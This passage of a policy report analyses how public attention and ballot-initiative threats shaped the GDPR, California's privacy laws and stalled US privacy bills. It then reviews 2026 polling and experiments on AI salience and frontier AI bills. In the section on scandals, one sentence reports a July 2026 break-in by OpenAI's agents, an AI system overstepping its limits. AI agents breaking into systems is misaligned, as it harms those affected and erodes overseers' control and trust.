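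Few people outside the industry were watching, and business groups had dominated the Commission's public consultations. Yet Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, found that the draft was closer to what privacy groups wanted. This counts against Culpepper's prediction that companies get their way on obscure issues. One likely reason is that data protection authorities, which had existed in European countries for decades, argued for several of the strict provisions. These are public bodies with their own experts, which Gormley would call proxy advocates.

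The draft then needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where national governments negotiate. Companies focused their lobbying on the Parliament first. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) reports that a woman who had been a member of the Parliament for 15 years led Facebook's team. One Austrian member said he had never experienced such lobbying.

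Members proposed more than 3,000 amendments in the civil liberties committee. Activists compared them with leaked lobbying papers and found that some members had copied passages word for word. Members on the right mostly copied from companies, and Greens copied from privacy groups. The activists judged that 1,263 amendments (40 percent) would weaken privacy, 943 (30 percent) would strengthen it and 953 were neutral. This suggests that companies were ahead, but not that they had already won.

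### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency collected data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled.

The leaks were about government spying and the GDPR was mostly about business, but privacy advocates in the Parliament and the Commission connected the two by arguing that weak rules for companies had made the spying easier. Days before the leaks, Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, had complained that the Parliament was only watering down existing law. In October the committee approved a strict text with one vote against. The full Parliament adopted it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, according to Statewatch's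 *MEPs tighten up rules to protect personal data in the digital era*.

Rossi concludes that attention reversed the balance of power, as Culpepper's theory predicts. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, add that it especially hurt foreign companies. European politicians who copied an amendment from an American company now risked looking as if they were helping American spies. If they are right, attention would hurt companies less when their own country's government regulates them, as California and Congress do with AI developers.

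The Parliament hadn't yet voted when Snowden's leaks came out, so nobody knows what it would have passed without them. Albrecht was a committed privacy activist with considerable control over the text, and the campaigners quoted in EDRi's *The four year battle for the protection of your data* (2018) credit both him and the leaks. But he was already in charge in May 2013, when he thought he was losing, so his role alone doesn't explain the change.

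### The Council's quieter negotiation

National governments settled their own version in June 2015, two years after the first leaks and mostly out of public view. Hildén compared the successive texts and found that public attention had little effect on this one. Where the Council and the Parliament disagreed, the Council usually prevailed. These are some of the provisions that changed:

| | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 |
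|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest fine, as a share of revenue** | 2% | 5% | 2%, but harder to impose | 4% |
| **Ordinary consent** | Explicit | Explicit | Unambiguous | Unambiguous |
| **Looser rules for data with names replaced by codes** | No | Yes | No separate category | No separate category |
| **Complaints by privacy groups on people's behalf** | Allowed | Allowed | Only if a person asks them to, unless national law says otherwise | Same as Council |

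The change from "explicit" to "unambiguous" consent mattered to advertisers, who had lobbied for it. Under the 1995 law, companies had treated a person's continued use of a service as unambiguous consent. The third row shows that the version written under public attention wasn't always stricter. The Parliament adopted looser rules for coded data when public attention was at its height, probably because the idea also appealed to medical researchers, and negotiators dropped those rules in the quieter talks that followed.

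Public attention had its clearest lasting effect on a clause about the subject of the scandal, American spying. The Parliament wanted to restrict when companies could hand Europeans' data to foreign authorities, and the final law includes a version of that restriction. Voters angry about the spying could understand this clause, but few would have had a view on whether companies could use data for the "legitimate interests" of third parties, which the final law allows.

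The rules on data breaches are the nearest equivalent to AI incident reporting. The Commission's draft required companies to report every breach to a regulator within 24 hours. Many companies wanted to drop the duty to notify consumers, and Kalyanpur and Newman, writing in Good Authority, count its survival as a victory for privacy groups. But both duties were weakened. Companies now have 72 hours to tell the regulator, they can skip the report if a risk to people is unlikely, and they have to tell the people affected only if the risk is high. Some of these changes were reasonable. Even EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had asked for the 72 hours, and people who get too many notices might start to ignore them. But the company makes the first judgment about how serious a breach is, and California's AI law has the same weakness.

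Governments share the blame with industry for the Council's text. They use personal data themselves, and many of the exceptions they added protected their own health registers, research and police work. EDRi counted 48 exceptions for member countries in the Council's draft. The exceptions also annoyed the large technology companies, which had hoped for a single set of rules.

Europe got a binding law that was, on balance, stronger than the one it replaced but weaker than the Parliament's version. Public attention helped block amendments that would have weakened it further. The law has applied since May 2018, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of it, including the duty to report breaches.

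### A ballot initiative with a withdrawal date

A privacy bill stalled in California's legislature in 2017 under pressure from technology companies, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, then paid for a ballot initiative that would let voters pass a privacy law without the legislature. His campaign collected 625,000 signatures, almost twice as many as it needed, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018).

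In March 2018, during the campaign, newspapers revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify before Congress that April, and the company stopped paying for the campaign against Mactaggart's initiative.

But the scandal didn't produce a law by itself. Mactaggart said that as late as May he had been convinced that the initiative was the only way to get one, and that the legislature had engaged only a week before it acted, according to IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018). The last week went like this:

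- On June 21, legislators turned AB 375, a dead privacy bill, into an alternative to the initiative.
- On June 25, the initiative qualified for the November ballot.
- On June 26, a Senate committee approved the bill, though Bollag (2018), in *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill*, reported that senators acknowledged it would need changes.
- On June 28, the last day on which Mactaggart could withdraw the initiative, the bill passed the Senate 36 to 0 and the Assembly 73 to 0, the governor signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew.

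The companies accepted a law they disliked because they expected the ballot initiative to be worse. The legislature can amend an ordinary law by majority vote, but it can't change a law that voters passed unless the measure allows it. Fighting the initiative would also have been expensive. Companies had contributed only about $1 million, but by some accounts they were prepared to spend $100 million.

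Some invented numbers can show how attention and the threat worked together. Suppose the initiative would cost the industry $500 million if it passed, and the legislature's bill would cost $300 million. Fighting the initiative costs $100 million whether or not it passes. If *p* is the chance that voters approve it, the companies should prefer the bill when

$$100 + 500p > 300, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 40\%.$$

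If a scandal raises *p* from 30 to 60 percent, the expected cost of fighting rises from $250 million to $400 million, and the companies should take the deal. Without an initiative, the same scandal doesn't expose them to this cost. They can oppose every bill and wait for people to lose interest.

Mactaggart could withdraw the initiative only until June 28. After that it would have been on the ballot whatever the legislature did, so companies would have had no reason to accept a bill. Legislators who wanted another month to study the text couldn't take it without losing the deal. Mactaggart also had a reason to settle, because he would get a law immediately instead of risking defeat in November.

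### What the deal contained

The law lets Californians find out what data a company holds about them, have much of it deleted and tell the company not to sell it. It went further than the initiative in some respects. Hunton's *California Assembly Bill Aims to Avert State Ballot Initiative Related to Privacy* (2018) notes that the law expanded what companies had to disclose about the data they collect.

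In return, companies won tight limits on lawsuits. People could sue over certain data breaches, but they mostly had to rely on the state attorney general to enforce the rest of the law. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the compromise, thought the bill might be weaker than the initiative but said the initiative had provided the leverage for a deal. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California, who had helped with the bill, called it "hastily drafted" on the day it passed and said it failed to provide the protections the public had demanded after Cambridge Analytica.

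Both sides could keep lobbying before the law took effect in January 2020. The first set of amendments became law within three months. In 2019, some legislators tried to close the loopholes and others tried to weaken the law further, but both efforts failed, according to a Wired article carried in Packet Storm's *The Fight Over The Fight For California's Privacy Future*. The law also lacked the resources needed for enforcement.

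Bob Hertzberg, the Senate's majority leader, had helped negotiate the 2018 deal so that voters wouldn't have to decide. He now urged Mactaggart to bypass the legislature and put a second initiative to a vote. Californians approved the measure, Proposition 24, in November 2020 with about 56 percent of the vote. It added protections for sensitive data, created a state privacy agency and limited the legislature to amendments that further the law's purpose.

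California did well on all four outcomes, though the first law was weaker than advocates wanted. The second measure helps explain why the law lasted. It created an agency, which Peters and Hogwood would expect to outlive public interest, and it made repeal harder even if the public stopped paying attention. California is also some of the best evidence that quiet negotiators get stronger rules when they have a credible alternative, because the same legislature had done nothing the year before. AI safety advocates could use the same method in states that allow initiatives, but they would need enough money to collect signatures and a proposal that companies thought voters would approve.

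### Three federal bills and two disputes

In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. It was the closest Congress had come to a general privacy law, but neither chamber voted on the bill. Nearly every attempt since has involved the same two disputes.

The first is about preemption, or whether federal law sets a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. Companies want a ceiling, as chemical companies did in 2016. The 2022 bill would have displaced most state privacy laws. Both votes against it in committee came from California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, objected that it didn't guarantee the protections her state already had.

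The second is about a "private right of action", which lets people sue a company themselves instead of waiting for the government to. California's law allows damages of $100 to $750 per person for certain breaches, so a company that loses the records of a million customers could owe between $100 million and $750 million. Companies fear that lawyers would bring such cases over minor mistakes. Privacy groups reply that regulators don't have the staff to pursue most violations. The 2022 bill offered as a compromise a limited right to sue that would begin after a delay. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate commerce committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak and didn't take it up.

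In 2024 Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, proposed a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, which again combined preemption with a right to sue. This time House Republican leaders objected, while civil rights groups turned against a revised draft that dropped protections against discrimination. The committee canceled its vote in June, shortly before it was due to start.

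House Republicans wrote the third bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. It would preempt state laws related to its provisions and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, with no private right to sue. It would require companies to collect only the data reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a hearing in June 2026 that this limit was weaker than the one in the earlier bipartisan bills, because a company could disclose a broad purpose in a policy that few people read. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) also describes doubts from two Republicans. One of them, Cliff Bentz of Oregon, admitted to scrolling quickly through such policies and clicking "yes".

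There was a good argument for a federal law, since only 22 states had privacy laws by then and people in the other 28 would gain protection. But Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that under the bill Californians could no longer delete their data from all data brokers in one step, and Maryland could no longer ban the sale of sensitive data. By late July the bill was stuck in committee with no timetable, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). It will expire with this Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first.

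Some privacy provisions may pass as part of a bill on children's internet safety. In June, House leaders from both parties agreed to add a few of them to the bill, including rules for data brokers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026)). Children's internet safety gets more public attention than data privacy, but Congress has found it hard to legislate on too. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House didn't pass it. The House's 2026 version lacks Senate support, largely because it leaves out a duty of care for companies.

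### Why Congress passed nothing

Neither a lack of attention nor Secret Congress explains Congress's failure to act well. Cambridge Analytica was a national scandal, and Zuckerberg testified to Congress rather than to California's legislature. If attention were enough, Congress should have been at least as likely to act as California. The 2022 bill had support from both parties and never became a major public cause, but it still failed. Senior members of the president's own party helped stop it, so they weren't trying to deny him a victory.

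A better explanation is that failing to pass a bill had different consequences in the two places. In California, a failed negotiation would lead to an expensive campaign and perhaps a stricter law. In Congress, failure left existing law in place, which was acceptable to those who could block a bill. California Democrats kept their state's law, and companies still faced no privacy law in most states in 2022.

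States have since passed more privacy laws, so companies have a stronger reason to want a federal one, but more members of Congress now have a state law to defend. Privacy groups like many of these laws, so they have less reason to give them up for a federal one than environmental groups had in 2016.

Europe had a similar dispute over national powers, but the 1995 law already covered every member country, so the governments were revising a common system. Each could protect some of its own rules through exceptions, and no single government could veto the result. Congress could copy the exceptions, and the 2022 bill included a few, but each one makes the law less attractive to the companies that want uniform rules.

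Party control also matters, since California's Democrats needed no Republican votes, while most bills in the US Senate need support from both parties. But it can't explain why AB 375 passed in 2018 after the 2017 bill stalled, because the same Democratic majority was in place both years and AB 375 passed unanimously.

Congress has failed for years to pass the single national privacy standard that some people wanted. People who wanted to protect California's law succeeded in blocking such a standard in 2022 and 2024. They didn't need a mass campaign, because a few well-placed legislators were enough.

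### Whether the famous laws were well drafted

Legislators passed California's first law in a week, and the rush left problems in the text. The law covered any business that handled data from 50,000 people, households or devices a year. A website would reach that number by logging 137 new devices a day, so the definition could include small businesses not usually thought of as data companies. On the day the bill passed, Assemblymember Ed Chau, one of its sponsors, was already talking about "technical clean up work".

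Cambridge Analytica made data privacy famous, but the law was rushed mainly because of the deadline for withdrawing the initiative. It forced the companies to settle and left no time for the careful drafting that technical rules need. Advocates who plan to use such a threat could reduce the problem by showing legislators a finished text months earlier, though legislators may put off reading it.

The GDPR took four years to pass, so haste doesn't explain its faults. It grew from 91 articles to 99, and the explanatory paragraphs before them from 139 to 173. Hildén thinks the national exceptions made it so complicated that only experts in data protection law can draw meaningful conclusions about what it requires. Many of those exceptions came from the Council, whose work few voters followed. The GDPR's consent rules also assumed that people would read what they agreed to. Companies responded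 with notices that made "accept" easier to find than "refuse", until regulators began to object. In an early case, French officials fined Google €50 million over how it obtained consent, an amount some commentators calculated to be about four hours of its revenue.

Attention therefore didn't determine how well either law was written. In California, the drafters were able to revise the law because Mactaggart could pay for a second initiative, Proposition 24, which raised the threshold to 100,000 people or households and stopped counting devices.

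## Polls and experiments on public attention to AI

Technology companies accepted California's privacy law because they thought voters would approve a stricter one. A similar threat over frontier AI would depend on how many people want regulation and how much they care about it. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but very few chose a candidate because of that issue.

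### How few people vote on AI

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar after the November midterms that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A figure given in a webinar deserves less weight than a published poll, but other surveys suggest the same.

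Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that most affected their vote for Congress. Sixty percent picked the cost of living, 39 percent jobs and the economy, and 34 percent healthcare. AI was not among the leading issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. That poll was for a new group that had reason to want AI to rank higher, since it was launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

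Poll questions that ask voters to name their top issues can hide moderate concern about AI. If every voter ranked AI sixth, none would name it when asked for their top issue or their top five. But a legislator worried about losing the next election would be right to focus more on grocery prices than on AI.

### How many people want regulation

When people don't have to rank AI against other problems, most want the government to do more about it. Three polls from that autumn give enough detail to compare: Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*; a University of Southern California survey described by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*; and Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), which uses the same 3,000 voters as Xu and colleagues.

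| Poll | Sample and date | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,074 likely voters, September 16–17 and 20 | The government needs to regulate AI, or it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide | 64% to 26%, with 10% unsure |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | 2,980 Americans, October | Whether the government does too little to regulate AI | 76% said too little |
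| Navigator Research | 3,000 midterm voters, November | A "progressive" position, that AI's risks and threats call for more regulation, or a "conservative" one | Progressive position ahead by 48 points |

Some of the variation probably comes from the wording. Rasmussen offered the free market as an alternative and got the lowest support. Navigator asked people whether they agreed with a statement that included the words "risks and threats". Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October also found that most voters wanted new rules.

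None of these questions is about a specific duty, such as incident reports or outside audits, so someone who wants "more regulation" may be thinking of deepfakes, layoffs or electricity bills. In the Southern California survey, 59 percent of Americans also said they don't trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centers, which train and run AI models. For big technology companies, the figure was 71 percent. Many people therefore want more regulation from a government they distrust, and some of them might turn against a bill once opponents described the agency that would enforce it.

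### Forty wins in 41 local votes

Local voters treated data centers very differently from how national voters treated AI. On the day of the midterms, the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about data centers, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. From the start of the year to November 13, the side opposing development won 46 of 47 measures, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

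The score overstates the effect of these votes, because nine of the 40 were non-binding. It also comes from an unusual set of places, since Ohio alone had 21 of the measures and a town is more likely to hold a vote if its residents are already angry. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a December vote on each of two bond deals, one worth up to $50 billion. But opposition in Ohio went beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

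Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Some of the concern was also about AI itself. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar, thought broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, though he didn't think their objections to bills and water use were irrational.

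The ballots fit the prediction that public campaigns are better at stopping things than at writing rules, since most of the binding measures stopped or restricted construction. A few were more precise. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Residents can understand and check those numbers, but they could hardly judge whether a risk of catastrophe is "materially" higher. A town's ban on a data center also doesn't require AI developers to test their models or report accidents.

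### Why these results are compatible

Wlezien's model of voting, in which each voter divides a fixed amount of weight among issues, explains most of the apparent contradiction. Suppose a voter gives prices a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.05. One candidate for Congress is 1 unit closer to her views on prices, and the other is 4 units closer on AI. Multiplying weight by distance gives 0.5 for prices and 0.2 for AI, so she votes for the first candidate despite the larger gap on AI. A ballot measure on a data center covers nothing else, so even a weight of 0.05 is enough to decide her vote if she votes on it.

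Strong local concern can also be hard to see in national averages. If 1 voter in 100 lived near a proposed data center and all of them considered it their top issue, a national poll would put the issue at 1 percent, but their local council members would hear about little else.

Cygnal's polling illustrates the difference between people's opinion on an issue and the weight they give it. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

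Given the 1 percent figure, advocates who want to put pressure on companies can make only a weak threat to cost legislators votes. A statewide ballot initiative on frontier AI would let voters decide on that issue alone, as the data center measures did, so companies might have to take it seriously even if AI stayed near the bottom of every list of priorities. Companies could still spend heavily to change voters' minds, and a reporting duty, unlike a data center measure, doesn't concern a noisy building nearby that would remind voters why they supported it.

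### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll, released on September 15, in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. A week later, Rasmussen Reports wrote that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on the issue.

The Times/Siena gap is within the margin of error, so that poll effectively shows a tie. Rasmussen did its interviews a few days later, in a month when warnings from inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer, were in the news and President Trump was attacking "doomers" online. The polls could also differ because of their wording or whom they counted as a voter. Neither result is a good guide to which party voters will come to favor on the issue.

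The parties tied on AI in the Times/Siena poll, but Democrats led on every other issue, including the economy (by 7 points) and the cost of living (by 8). If voters had simply applied their general view of the parties to AI, Democrats should have led there too. Many voters apparently hadn't yet linked AI to either party. Views on AI differed widely by age, with Republicans 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

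Democrats and Republicans differ on AI regulation, but majorities of both want more of it. In the Southern California survey, 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the data center votes. Opinion about AI is much less polarized than opinion about COVID-19 was.

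Politicians and pollsters may be treating AI as a partisan issue before voters do. Rothschild describes Trump's approach to AI as "all-gas, no-brakes", other Republicans as more nuanced and Democrats as lacking a common position. Navigator labeled support for AI regulation "progressive". Yglesias and Bazelon warn advocates against this kind of label, and Frances Lee's research suggests that presidents tend to deepen partisan division on an issue when they take a side. If they are right, the 18-point gap should grow as AI gets more attention, but one survey can't show whether it has started to.

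### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, run in February, May and June 2024. All participants were American except for half of those in the May experiment, who were British.

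One experiment randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines differed in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large the impact would be.

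The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The effects on concern about present harms were inconsistent:

- In February, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5.
- In May, they rated the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points out of 10. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing.
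- In June, the largest experiment found no effect on present harms that survived the adjustment.

In the June experiment, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. So the results give advocates little reason to fear that warning about extinction will make voters care less about bias or lost jobs.

These results are weaker evidence about salience, because participants could rate every risk as serious, whereas a legislature has limited time and must choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the finding does not show whether extinction narratives affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading a few headlines, so the effect may have faded within days. A long campaign might have a larger effect.

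### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

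Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children were a close second and the most consistent. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages, so one will come first even if none of them would lead anyone to act. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy, research and communications groups and openly argue for mobilizing the public, so they were not neutral about whether a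 good message exists.

Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* outlines a plan for randomized experiments in Britain and the United States. In a March 2026 trial, the group measured how willing 3,467 adults in Britain were to act after reading about different harms. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100 and jobs scored 58. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing a petition during a survey takes little effort.

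In both studies, extinction was a poor recruiting message, but the best message differed. The British ranking is closer to what happened in American towns, where people organized around water and electricity. For a frontier safety law, though, the middling score for weapons of mass destruction may be the most useful result. That topic is much closer to what developers' safety frameworks cover than jobs or children are, and it didn't repel people as extinction did.

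### Scandals and radical protesters

Advocates can also wait for a company to do something wrong. For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jae-Hee Jung and Taeku Lee ran survey experiments in several countries, in which people who read news coverage of bank scandals came to favor stricter regulation of banks. This supports Culpepper's claim that press coverage can change what ordinary people want from regulators on a technical subject, a part of his theory that his takeover cases couldn't test.

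The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a scandal of this kind, but public opinion on regulation hardly changed. Rasmussen found that 61 percent of voters in March and 64 percent in September wanted the government to regulate AI, a rise small enough that sampling error alone could explain it. Because so many people already favor regulation, a scandal may do more to increase how much they care about it than to change their minds, and the two Rasmussen polls didn't measure how much voters cared.

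A movement's own behavior can affect opinion too. Leicht fears that radical protesters will discredit moderate policy groups, but the best-known experiments on the radical flank effect found the opposite. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants supported a moderate group more, and saw it as more reasonable, if they had also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

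*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British randomized trial in which people read articles about disruptive environmental protests. The results were more mixed. The share of readers who named the environment as a top national problem rose by 13 percent, from a baseline of 13 percent, and support for three environmental policies rose by 3 percent, from a baseline of 47 percent. But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 percent, from a baseline of 54 percent. The articles had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do.

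Animal rights and climate are long-established causes, and the American experiments presented the moderates and the radicals as separate groups. Leicht worries that people who have barely heard of AI safety can't tell the two apart, and none of these experiments tested that. The drop in environmentalist identity is closer to his concern, because a protest may win support for a policy while making fewer people want to belong to the movement behind it.

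### From opinions to a legislator's vote

A large change in opinion about AI can have little effect on an election if few people vote on the issue. Suppose that 1 percent of voters decide on AI alone, that they favor the candidate who supports regulation by three to one, and that they would otherwise have split evenly. That candidate's margin grows by half a percentage point, which could matter only in a very close race. If 10 percent of voters decided on AI alone, the margin would grow by 5 points, and many legislators would have to pay attention. A campaign that raised support for regulation from 76 to 80 percent without making anyone care more would have much less effect than one that increased the share of voters who decide on AI.

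None of the experiments observed a legislature, where members respond to party leaders, donors and lobbyists as well as to voters. Legislators may also react to public anger that they expect but haven't yet seen. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. He took this as a response to public resistance, but said he hadn't seen their internal polling.

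## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

State legislators began regulating AI when few voters were thinking about it, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how the parties behaved in that period. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got survey answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also traced four cases of lawmaking from 2019 to 2022 through hearings, amendments and votes.

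### What made early AI bills partisan

Democrats and Republicans in the survey mostly agreed that AI needed attention. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, and 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. They disagreed about methods, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Republicans gave much more weight than Democrats to what private companies said.

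Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight:

- **How sponsors define the problem.** Idaho's 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial began partly as a bill about racial bias. After objections, its Republican sponsor emphasized transparency and dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously.
- **Which policy tool they choose.** In 2019, Illinois required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent, with support from both parties. Some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race, though it had no enforcement provisions.
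- **Who takes part.** When Colorado debated insurers' use of AI in 2021, insurance associations testified against civil rights and consumer groups, no academics appeared, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed them. Some Republicans voted for the limits, although they were stricter than the insurance law.
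- **Which policy area the bill belongs to.** Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators didn't treat it as just another bill about crime.

Jacobson and colleagues call the last tactic "subsystem shopping". A new subject like AI does not yet belong to an established policy area, so sponsors can attach it to whichever area is least contested. For example, they could present an incident-reporting rule as a bill about emergency planning or about corporate power.

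A sponsor can make these choices whether or not the public is watching, which suggests that an AI bill can become famous without becoming partisan. But the choices that won votes from both parties often weakened the bills. Jacobson and colleagues suspect a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a notice requirement because it implicitly approves the use of AI and may prevent stricter rules, while Democrats accept it as a first step toward those rules.

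They think bipartisan openings have narrowed since 2022 because AI became attached to subjects the parties already fought over, developers coordinated their lobbying better, and legislators moved from disclosure to more demanding rules. Public attention grew over the same years, and the study can't separate its effect from the effects of these other changes. The study also covers only bills that passed, and no Californian answered the survey.

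Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist, found a similar split in his study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. He told Grossmann (2025), in *Making AI policy*, that Democrats were more interested in consumer protection bills, while bills to attract investment showed no clear party pattern. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 newer bills and found the most activity in wealthier, younger and Democratic-leaning states. California, New York and Illinois, which passed the frontier AI laws, are all in that group. The laws' sponsors did not need Republican votes, but still had to persuade Democratic governors.

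### The veto of SB 1047 and the expert report

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also included a form of liability for developers, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (West Hawaii Today, 2024) reports that it divided the AI industry and drew criticism from prominent Democrats.

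In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions and miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI was heading.

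His objection about size probably wasn't decisive, because the law he signed a year later also selects models by computing power and adds a revenue threshold.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report came out in June 2025. It recommended:

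- public information about models' risks and developers' safeguards;
- independent evaluations of safety;
- protection for whistleblowers, possibly including those who report dangerous acts that break no law;
- incident reports that are mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

The report compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. But it also told policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. It warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model.

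Both sides used the report to support their positions. Anthropic said that SB 53 put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice, without the technical mandates of the previous year's bill. Business groups quoted the warning about thresholds to argue against SB 53's focus on large companies. The report gave both sides common terms for their argument, but the legislature departed from it on independent evaluations and company size.

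### How SB 53 got weaker between July and September

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025, after a committee added several of the experts' recommendations. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), one from July and one from September, show how the bill changed.

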